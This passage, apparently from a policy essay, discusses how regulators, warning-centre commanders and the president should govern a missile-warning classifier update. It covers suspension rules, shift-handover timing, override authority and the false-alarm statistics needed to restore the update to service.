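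The decision is harder if the last approved version no longer runs, which leaves only the update and the old software. In peacetime, the regulator should still suspend the update, since nobody has shown that it finds more missiles. In a crisis, a commander could reasonably want every possible detection, but leaders are also more likely to believe a false alarm. The crew could rely on the old software while a separate analyst monitored the update's output and reported anything unusual as unconfirmed.

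The operator should make the change at a shift handover, not during an alert, and tell Strategic Command which region is affected. Whoever is in charge of the warning centre should be able to switch the classifier off, but only the regulator should be able to allow it back into use. The president could overrule the regulator for 30 days, in writing and with notice to Congress. The original approval should set out all of this, including the number of false alarms that triggers a suspension, because nobody will want to negotiate it during a crisis.

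The update will be slow to return to service. The old software raises a false alarm about once in 3,000 detections, so the contractor would need about 9,000 detections without a false alarm to show that a repaired classifier does better. At 20 a day, the new satellite would take 15 months to supply them.
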